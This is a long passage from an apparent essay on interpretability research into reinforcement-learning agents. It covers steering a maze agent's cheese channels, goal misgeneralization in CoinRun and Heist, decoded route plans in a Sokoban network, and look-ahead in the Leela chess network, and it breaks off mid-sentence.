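To measure this, they took the cheese out of the maze, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and computed how likely the mouse was to walk straight there. A long path has more steps at which to go wrong, so they used the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

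$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps in the shortest path to the target, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average $P$ of 0.647 over all targets, and editing all eleven channels, each with a smaller value of +1.0, gave 0.695.

These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse that took each step correctly with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without an error only about 1.3% of the time, rising to about 2.6% at 0.695. The real success rate is higher than these figures because a mouse that takes a wrong step can turn back and still arrive. When asked about the largest mazes, one team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner about half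 the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time.

Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner are the hardest to reach. The mouse rarely goes there without the edit. The edit raises the probability of reaching a square at any distance from that route, but it competes with the mouse's remaining tendency to head for the corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. This is plausible because moving the cheese changes the picture, so all the channels that respond to cheese change consistently with each other. An edit to channel 55 leaves the other 127 channels at that layer with the values they would have in a maze with no cheese.

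The edit is also cruder than the signal it imitates. The 16×16 grid of activations does not line up with the 25×25 grid of squares, so no activation stands for exactly one square. Real cheese also produces a patch of values whose strength comes from training, while the experimenters chose a single value by trial and error. Part of the gap could come from this poor imitation, so the gap doesn't measure how many cheese-tracking circuits are missing from the list.

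### Taking cheese away and adding a corner

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with differences between whole sets of activations. To make the cheese vector, they ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size in place of the vector made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

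Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector signals to the rest of the network that there is no cheese at that spot, while adding it signals that there definitely is, which the network can already detect. If so, one maze's cheese vector should work in another maze only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that the vector transferred only when the two cheese positions were within about two squares of each other.

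A reader of the post made the same point by imagining the subtraction at the first layer, where it would erase the cheese from the picture. The team had argued that their subtraction was less trivial than this, because they computed the vector with the mouse at the start and applied it with the mouse elsewhere. However, convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions, so at this depth cheese in the middle of the picture can affect at most 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the top-left corner only 25. If the mouse is so far from the cheese that no activation depends on both, the subtraction produces exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. When the two are closer, the results can differ. The paper reports that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few mazes it doesn't.

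The top-right vector is the difference between a maze altered so that a path leads to the extreme top-right square and the original maze, where the path stops lower down. Adding it makes the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it does not reduce that likelihood, which surprised Mini and colleagues. They suggest that the network tracks the priority of reaching the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority.

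A simpler account would explain both vectors. The two mazes behind the top-right vector differ in their walls, so the vector may just carry the information that the corner is open. If so, adding the vector in a maze whose corner is closed would have an effect, but subtracting it would not, because that information was never there. The cheese is already in the maze, so subtracting the cheese vector would have an effect and adding it would not. On this account, information that there is cheese should attract the mouse in a maze without any, and the edits to channel 55 show roughly that.

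The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, which made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the extreme top right. The network seems to store the two pieces of information separately enough to edit one without disrupting the other.

### A motive or a belief

The original post presented channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader, CatGoddess, asked why it wasn't "simply encoding the agent's belief about where the cheese is". That belief should be the first thing to change when the cheese moves, and channel 55 changes in this way.

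The team gave two replies. The first was that several channels encode the cheese's position, but each seems to trigger a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for instance, affects only certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 or 88 has broad and similar effects. Each channel would then trigger its own small motive. The second reply was that by "cheese-seeking motivation", the team meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. Any motive has to be built from parts that are not motives, so it is unsurprising that one part just records a position.

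CatGoddess accepted that motives reduce to simpler parts, but replied that editing beliefs is a poor way to control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, nobody can reliably predict which false belief will make it do a particular thing, such as put the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow that kind of control, and those parts would deserve to be called its values. One of the team agreed, and said their main interest was in how training forms motives.

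The experiments support the objection, because all the edits to the cheese channels change where the mouse goes but none changes how it responds to cheese. The mouse walks to an empty square, just as the kitchen robot drives to the empty window.

The limited reach of the convolutional layers supports the same conclusion. The activation over a distant piece of cheese cannot depend on where the mouse is, because information about the mouse has not travelled that far. Yet the regression showed that the mouse's choice depends on its distance from the cheese. So the network must weigh the cheese against the corner mostly in later layers, with channel 55 supplying one of the inputs. The first reply may still be right that different channels feed different cheese-seeking computations, but then the motives lie in those computations, not in the channels the team edited.

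We know from the mouse's movements before and after the edits that it is not avoiding the cheese. The network's encoding of the cheese's location would not establish this on its own. To find a motive in the activations, researchers would need an edit that changes how the mouse responds to the cheese without changing the encoded location.

### Late channels that point the way

A later investigation of the same network started instead at the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to get the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations differed sharply between the two mazes. Their sum is high when the path to the cheese leads up, and in mazes like those in training, a sum above 30 means the cheese is almost certainly that way. Channel 73 does the same for paths that lead right.

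When the cheese is outside the 5×5 region, these channels often indicate the path to the top-right corner instead. In large mazes where the mouse was on the decision square and channel 73 was strongly active, the cheese was to the right in 98% of cases if it was inside the region. If it was outside, the cheese was to the right in 33% of cases, and the top-right corner was to the right in the other 67%. The mouse went right in 98% of cases in both groups. Strong activation of channel 73 seems to make later layers move the mouse right, whether that leads to the cheese or the corner.

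Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel contains the misgeneralized goal, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. In one maze, setting sixteen of the most relevant channels to zero changed many of the mouse's moves, but it still went to the cheese, so the information that guides it there must also be elsewhere.

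The late channels give the next move, but an observer who reads "up" can't tell what the mouse is heading for, because the same signal can lead to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. The early channels give the position of the cheese whether or not the mouse will go there, so they don't show whether the cheese is its target. One guess in the investigation is that the conflict arose because the network learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, and training ended before the first habit had disappeared.

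### Keys, chests and a gem

A maze with one piece of cheese gives researchers little chance to watch a network switch between targets. Langosco and colleagues built a harder environment in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

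*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the rival objective as a reward for collecting keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two objectives lead to nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, they usually lead to different behaviour, because an agent that values keys will make long detours for keys it can't use. Finding a channel that tracks the keys would not be enough to tell which objective an agent has, since an agent that values only chests also needs to find keys.

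Langosco and colleagues adapted this test from Heist, a game in which the agent uses up to three keys to open locks in the order blue, green and red, and then reaches a gem. Researchers have since trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on the original game and examined how it chooses its next target. They built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different item in each arm, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the agent that hoards keys, it still pursues a key that was useful in training but has no use in this maze.

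This network has no equivalent of the cheese channels. When the researchers swapped one item for another at the end of a corridor, the same channels responded in almost the same pattern, but at a different overall level. So they added one constant to every activation in a layer. With +4.8 added in the last convolutional layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze.

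The activations during normal play may explain why this works. Strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each item. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If this explanation is right, the edit again changes something like a belief, here about how much of the task is done. The explanation doesn't cover why a negative constant leads to the red key, which the researchers are also unsure about.

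Setting the activations over chosen arms of the maze to zero, a value that occurs in normal play, gave a cleaner result. In every trial, the agent then avoided those arms and went to the unedited one. The same edit worked when the items were shuffled between the arms, so it acts on places rather than particular items.

Probes also predicted which item the agent would collect next, with 99.3% accuracy at the third convolutional layer. But in an ordinary game, the next item is always the first one still on the board, so a probe could score just as well by detecting which items remain, even if the network had no representation of a target. These results come mostly from one saved version of one small network and may not apply to the larger network that Mini and colleagues studied.

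### When the critic and the policy disagree

None of these experiments looked for a value signal, although the training method behind all these agents produces one. It trains a critic alongside the actor, the output that chooses the moves. In Langosco and colleagues' networks, the two outputs share convolutional layers, so the critic might seem a good place to look for the agent's objective.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

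They then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A researcher who inferred the objective from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the end wall.

To check this against the agent's behaviour, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that chose its moves by the critic's values should stop at the wall, or return to it after passing through. The actual agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's value peaked just before it. Neither the policy nor the critic matched the reward, which was for reaching the coin.

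The formula from the corridor would make matters worse here. Suppose the critic gives a value of 9 just before the wall and 4 beyond it. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, the inferred reward for passing through the wall is $9 - 0.999 \times 4 \approx 5$. The formula produces this reward because it assumes that a value falls along the agent's chosen path when the agent has just collected something. Neither the game nor the critic's preference for the wall supports the inferred reward.

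Langosco and colleagues ran this test only in CoinRun, so it does not show whether the maze network's critic assigns the most value to the cheese, the corner or something else. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value-like signals in other agents trained by the same method (*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*) and had some success in the late layers of the critic. A value estimate should be easiest to find in those layers, but the permeable wall result shows that the actor need not follow it.

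## A Sokoban agent that stores its planned moves

A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban stores whole routes, sometimes 50 moves ahead. Researchers have decoded these routes, changed them and worked out much of how the network builds them. In the maze network, researchers could read the position of the cheese and, in later layers, the next move, but not a route from that move to the cheese.

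### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it, but the player can't pull it back, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on this game with the following rewards:

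- −0.1 for every step;
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off;
- +10 for finishing the level.

The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the designers gave the network no simulator of the game and no search procedure. Even so, in that paper's experiments the agent solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of an agent that plans.

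The DRC agents discussed here have three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, laid over the board as the maze network's channels are over the maze. Unlike the maze network, they have memory, because activations carry over from one step to the next. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Separate outputs then give the action probabilities and the critic's estimate of future reward.

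Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for 250 million steps instead of 2 billion, and they report a step penalty of only 0.01. The two teams found similar plans in their agents, but the argument below about the step penalty concerns Taufeeque and colleagues' agent.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store facts about individual squares, and they probed for two of them. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can label the squares only after watching the rest of the game, so a probe that gets the labels right predicts the agent's behaviour.

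Each probe uses only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 on the four directions. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1.) Probes on the raw contents of the square scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth. A single square of the board contains very little information, so a fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe a 3×3 patch. The scores were then 0.93 to 0.94 for the activations and 0.40 to 0.42 for the board. The larger patch hardly helped the probes on the activations, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

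The agent might instead have stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes trained on the board, although they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. The plan therefore looks more like a set of directions attached to squares of the board than a list of moves.

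The arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets. If two boxes' routes lead to the same target, the agent often redirects one of them, and if the experimenters add a wall across a route, a new route forms around it.

The agent's plan improves with extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, giving it 15 ticks to compute before it moved. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became an increasingly accurate prediction of the agent's later actions.

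They also built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward at once, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time steps. With corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra time steps respectively to solve at least half. In the decoded plans, a route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the mouth, the plan to push the near box onto the near target disappears.

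The decoded plans suggest that, in the long corridors, the agent moved before its plan was complete. Someone who watched only its moves might conclude that its goal was to reach the nearest box rather than to finish the level. Here the activations help distinguish a lack of ability from a different goal.

### Forcing the longer route

To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of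 similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets. In a level with only two routes, some random vectors will push the agent onto the other route by chance. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for box routes in the third, where random vectors almost never worked.

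In the maze, editing channel 55 sent the mouse to an empty square. In Sokoban, whenever an edit to the stored route succeeded, the agent took a longer route but still put every box on a target. Because the edit changed only how the agent got there, the stored route is part of the plan, and the objective must lie in whatever makes routes end at targets.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the 2024 agent and found they could read its plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in its three layers, they classed 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements, and 29 that combine several directions. A strong activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about 10 to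 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

Because the box and agent channels each stand for one direction of movement, the researchers could look at the weights between channels and see how a route forms:

1. Filters at the input respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and switch on path channels in the squares beside them.
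2. Other filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments by one square at a time. They work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the segments meet. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a segment tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along a segment that has hit a dead end and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
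4. Where segments in different directions compete for a square, their short-term channels inhibit each other. The strongest activation suppresses the rest.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps directly. In one level, a segment of the plan ran into a wall and the network backtracked. When they made the negative activation at the wall positive, the plan continued through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activations in short-term channels, including the competition between directions. To test the competition, they cut the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

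The network derives the agent's moves from the boxes' routes. The agent's channels copy a box's route, shifted one square to where the agent must stand to push. They also compute a path for the agent to reach the box, and a few other channels select the next move. The researchers trained four more networks from different starting weights. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most had the pattern of mutual inhibition.

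### What erasing and editing the channels does

If path channels hold the plan, the network should solve fewer levels when their memory is erased. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the stored values of chosen channels to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the picture of the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels. Because erasing more channels does more damage, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%.

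The 37 other channels include eight that mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. The network sees the targets at every step and can work out their positions again, so the small drop doesn't mean that the agent can do without knowing where they are. A half-built route doesn't appear in the picture, so the network has to remember it. This kind of ablation finds what the network has to remember, but an objective may depend on information that the network doesn't have to remember.

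Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent or a box take a different direction and compared the results with those of edits based on the probes from the 2024 paper.

| What the edit targets | Probe's F1 score | Edits through the probe, average | Edits through the probe, best case | Edits to the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
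| Directions of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | – |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | – |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternative directions works, and the channel scores are computed the same way. The averages are much lower, partly because edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end often fail. The channels do far better than the probes on the agent's moves, but on boxes their lead is less than four points, which is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't carry it.

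The last row, which target gets a box next, matters most for the objective because it seems more like a goal than any direction of travel does. The probe for it predicts poorly, and edits based on it rarely work. The destination may simply be wherever a route connects, rather than a target the network picks before looking for a route. This is a suggestion rather than a finding, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in some other form.

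### A value function without a step cost

Taufeeque and colleagues further argue that path activations resemble a learned Q-function, which gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Positive activation spreads back from targets along a route, much as a future reward raises the value of the moves that lead to it. Negative activation spreads back from obstacles, and where two moves compete, the one with the higher activation wins.

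The training reward gives two reasons to prefer short routes. Each extra step costs 0.1, and the discount factor of 0.97 makes the reward for finishing worth less if it comes later. Suppose the agent wastes $k$ steps just before the end. The loss from receiving the final 10 late, divided by the loss from the extra penalties, is

$$\frac{10\,(1-\gamma^k)}{0.1\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)} = \frac{100\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma} \approx 3.1$$

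So lateness reduces the agent's return about three times as much as the penalties do, regardless of how many steps it wastes. A true value function for this reward would be clearly lower at the start of a long route than at the start of a short one.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, path activations reflect neither the penalty nor the discount. This makes them a poor input for the formula that recovers a reward from values. If the activation has the same strength $a$ along a finished route, the formula gives each push a small bonus of $a - 0.97a = 0.03a$, even though training imposed a penalty. The activations may rank competing moves, but they don't measure future reward.

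The agent normally takes short routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this is because route segments grow by a limited number of squares per tick, so a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. Once a route connects them, its activations strengthen and suppress competing routes.

They tested this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one of 7 squares and one of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's memory before the first move, each with two squares missing. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation, and the agent took it. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the agent took the shorter one. They conclude that the network values a plan closer to completion over a shorter plan.

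The critic seems to track the length of the plan. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict its output almost perfectly from activations averaged over the whole board. They think it probably counts the squares the agent will step on, which nearly determines the remaining reward. They also looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would conclude that it includes a penalty for every step, but the mechanism that chooses between routes appears not to use the count.

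### Part of the objective or part of the planner

This agent's objective may be to get the boxes onto targets in as few steps as possible, with a planner that is good but imperfect at finding short routes. Alternatively, its objective may be only to get the boxes onto targets, with a planner that uses the first connecting route it finds. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine how to divide an agent into a planner and a reward, and on ordinary levels this agent would make nearly the same moves under either description.

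The experiment with the pre-written routes distinguishes the two descriptions because it removes the short route's early advantage. If the agent were comparing lengths, it should still have chosen the 7-square route over the 13-square one. It chose the longer route, which favours the description that attributes the preference for short routes to the planner.

However, the test used only one level, with a starting memory that would never arise in play. Both routes were missing the same number of squares, so something incidental could have decided the result. For instance, the inhibition between directions isn't symmetrical, and in another of the paper's examples it breaks a tie in favour of pushing down over pushing right. The follow-up, in which the shorter route also had fewer squares missing, fits both descriptions. A more convincing test would give the longer route fewer missing squares,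 and would be repeated in many levels and their mirror images.

Bush and colleagues provide some evidence without writing to the agent's memory. In five levels, they removed a wall mid-game, which opened a shorter route for a box. The agent's plan switched to the new route in three levels and kept the old one in two. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Keeping the old route fits a planner that settles on the first route it finds, but an agent that prefers short routes might also fail to notice the change, since walls never disappear in training. The three switches show that the agent can replace an established route with a better one.

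In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps in an almost empty level. When they stopped, the agent worked out a shorter route and took it. This seems to point the other way, but they had edited the plan only at the box's current square, so the agent may have had no complete long route in memory to compete with the short one.

Before its first push, the agent sometimes paces in a loop to gain time for planning, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An observer who saw only its moves might infer that it doesn't mind wasting steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improves about 60% faster per step during these loops than at comparable moments outside them, and that forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early loops. They also trained new networks that could stand still for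 a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more and paced less, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same.

The step penalty therefore shaped what the networks learned, but this doesn't mean that any of them represents the penalty internally. Each network was trained with one step penalty and doesn't receive it as an input, so the experimenters can't change the penalty for a trained network and see whether its behavior changes. Training could have produced both the pacing and the preference for short routes by keeping whatever behavior worked at the time.

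The present evidence suggests that the agent's preference for short routes between a box and a target comes from its planner, not its objective. The experimenters could remove the preference by changing which route had the head start, and the box still went to the target. The same mechanism also favours straight routes over bent ones and sometimes down over right, but pushing boxes down is clearly not the agent's objective. Taken literally, the definition of an internal objective in *High-level interpretability* would include all these biases because they help select actions, so it needs a way to exclude the quirks of a search.

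One could object that short routes, unlike downward pushes, were rewarded in training. If training kept these dynamics because they save steps, then in a sense the agent's choices are organised to save steps. Researchers could test part of this objection by training the same architecture with no step penalty and no discounting. Since its filters can extend a route only one square at a time, the agent might still prefer short routes, in which case the preference would not come from the reward.

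The conclusion also covers only part of the agent. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves on to another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch. A penalty for steps could affect that decision, so nobody has yet shown that the agent lacks one, even though the path channels do.

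The question of discounting also arises on larger boards, where limited planning ability explains the agent's failures better than impatience does. The agent learned on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, so distant boxes and targets never connect. A value function with a discount factor would also fade with distance, so the fading could mean that the agent doesn't value distant targets enough to pursue them. But an impatient agent gives up a distant reward for something better nearby, and here the only alternative was further step penalties until time ran out. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, and this change is better described as improving its ability to plan than as making it more patient.

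### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

FAR AI, the research organisation where Taufeeque and colleagues work, called this agent a mesa-optimizer when it announced the 2024 paper. The paper itself was more tentative and reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest value. The 2025 paper states that mesa-optimizers that act as agents do exist, citing the planning process and the learned value function as evidence.

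Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective that guides it. The 2025 results are good evidence of the search, because the agent represents competing route segments at the same time, drops dead ends, and settles on one route. It doesn't search through complete plans and score each one, but the definition doesn't clearly require that.

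It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. Researchers have not found a part of it that takes a plan and returns a score. The strength of an activation serves as both the plan and its rating, and that strength depends on how far a segment has grown, whether the segment is straight and which way it points. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function" in their slides. If the network had a separate objective function, researchers could read it, or replace it to make the same planner pursue a different goal. The nearest equivalent in this network is the set of input filters that start routes at boxes and targets.

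Taufeeque and colleagues also say that the learned value function leaves out the training reward's step penalty, a difference they consider benign. If the preference for short routes belongs to the planner, this is a real difference between the agent's objective and its reward. It has little effect on ordinary levels because the planner compensates for the missing penalty.

### Why boxes belong on targets

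Unlike the maze network's cheese channels, the path channels are enough on their own to show that the agent isn't avoiding its targets, because they contain routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that the agent also planned routes in unusual levels with five or six boxes and targets. Routes between boxes and targets formed even when the agent itself was not on the board, although in some cases they later vanished. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent searches for plans that achieve the goal of connecting boxes with targets.

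This describes the planner well, but an agent could use such a planner to pursue several different objectives. It might be trying to put each box on a target, or to finish the level, with the boxes as a means. The corridor levels narrow this down a little. With enough time, the agent gives up an immediate reward for the near box to place both boxes, so it isn't pursuing only the next +1. However, it could do this without representing a finished level. The route into the corridor crosses the square where the near box would have gone, and a conflict between two routes would be enough to change the plan.

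One failure that Taufeeque and colleagues describe fits this more local picture. In one level, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. We might expect an agent with a clear representation of the finished level to send one of the boxes elsewhere. But the agent could have the finished level as its objective and plan badly, so the failure is only weak evidence for the local picture.

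It is also unclear which features the network uses to identify a target. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent receives each square as a single coloured pixel, and the filters that start routes at targets respond to the target colour. Researchers could adapt Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem and the red line by adding decoy squares that share part of that colour and checking whether routes start from those too.

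Another rival explanation is that the agent's objective is to end the game as soon as possible. Placing the last box ends the game and stops the step penalties, and the agent's only other way to end it is to wait for the time limit. An agent with this objective would also learn to push boxes onto targets and would need the same routes. The path channels contain no step cost, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the objective could have shaped the input filters during training without appearing anywhere as a cost. Because the game always ends when the level is solved, training never distinguished an agent whose objective is to put the boxes on the targets from one whose objective is to end the game.

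## A chess network whose plan and final move disagree

The Sokoban agent usually carries out the plan that researchers read from its activations, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, sometimes does not. In thousands of chess puzzles, its middle layers favour the winning move but its output favours a different one. The network also predicts who will win, so researchers can compare the plan, the prediction and the move.

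### What the two heads learn

Leela chooses moves by tree search, trying out sequences of moves and evaluating the resulting positions. A neural network guides the search. The version discussed here is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, attention heads copy information between squares. At the end, a policy head gives each legal move a probability, and a value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

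The two heads have different training targets, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they updated in 2026. The training data come from games that Leela plays against itself. Before each move, the search repeatedly follows the moves with the highest

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $P_a$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, and $n$ is the total for all moves from the same position. $Q_a$ is the value head's win probability minus its loss probability, averaged over the positions reached through the move. $c$ sets how much weight the policy head gets. At first the search mostly follows the policy head, but the second term shrinks for moves it has tried often, so the search then relies more on $Q_a$.

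The policy head learns to predict the share of search visits each move will receive, and the value head learns to predict the game's result. Training therefore rewards the policy head for predicting a search that favours winning positions, and only indirectly for winning.

Most of the experiments below leave out the search and treat the policy head's top move as the network's choice. A similar Leela network playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. Without the search, the value head has no influence on the move, because the two heads share the 15 layers but neither receives the other's output.

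### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues asked whether this network considers future moves without search. They used Lichess puzzles in which only one first move wins. The second move is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

They patched in activations from slightly altered positions, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

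This information can affect the first move only if it reaches the square where that move lands. One attention head in layer 12 helps carry it there. Zeroing the single entry of that head that links the two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

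Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Their attention follows the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's square through the heads that matched the moving piece. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

The choice of puzzles limits what these results show. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. They dropped those that a much smaller network could solve, those with no obvious reply for the opponent, and those in which Leela gave any of the player's correct moves a probability below 50%. The last rule is reasonable because a network that misses the solution may not represent it at all. But it also makes the best line and the network's chosen line the same in every puzzle, so the experiments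 can't show whether a decoded line determines the move. The 92% is also not an estimate for chess positions in general. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

Jenner and colleagues examined one line per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines and alternative lines. Patching the square of the fifth move had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. Patching the square of the seventh move had a small effect, and probes for that move did only slightly better than probes on a random network.

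To study alternative lines, Cruz searched four million puzzles for cases where the network had no strong preference between two first moves and each had a clear continuation. Only 609 qualified. Patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. However, the effects were modest, and the groups of puzzles Cruz reports contain 36 to 111 examples each.

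The head in layer 12 also carried information back along the correct line in puzzles where the network preferred another move. A decoded line may therefore be only a candidate that the network rejects. Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues wanted to see how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They adapted the logit lens, a method that sends the activations of a middle layer to the output head as if the later layers had nothing to add. Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales its activations after every step. Layer $\ell$ computes

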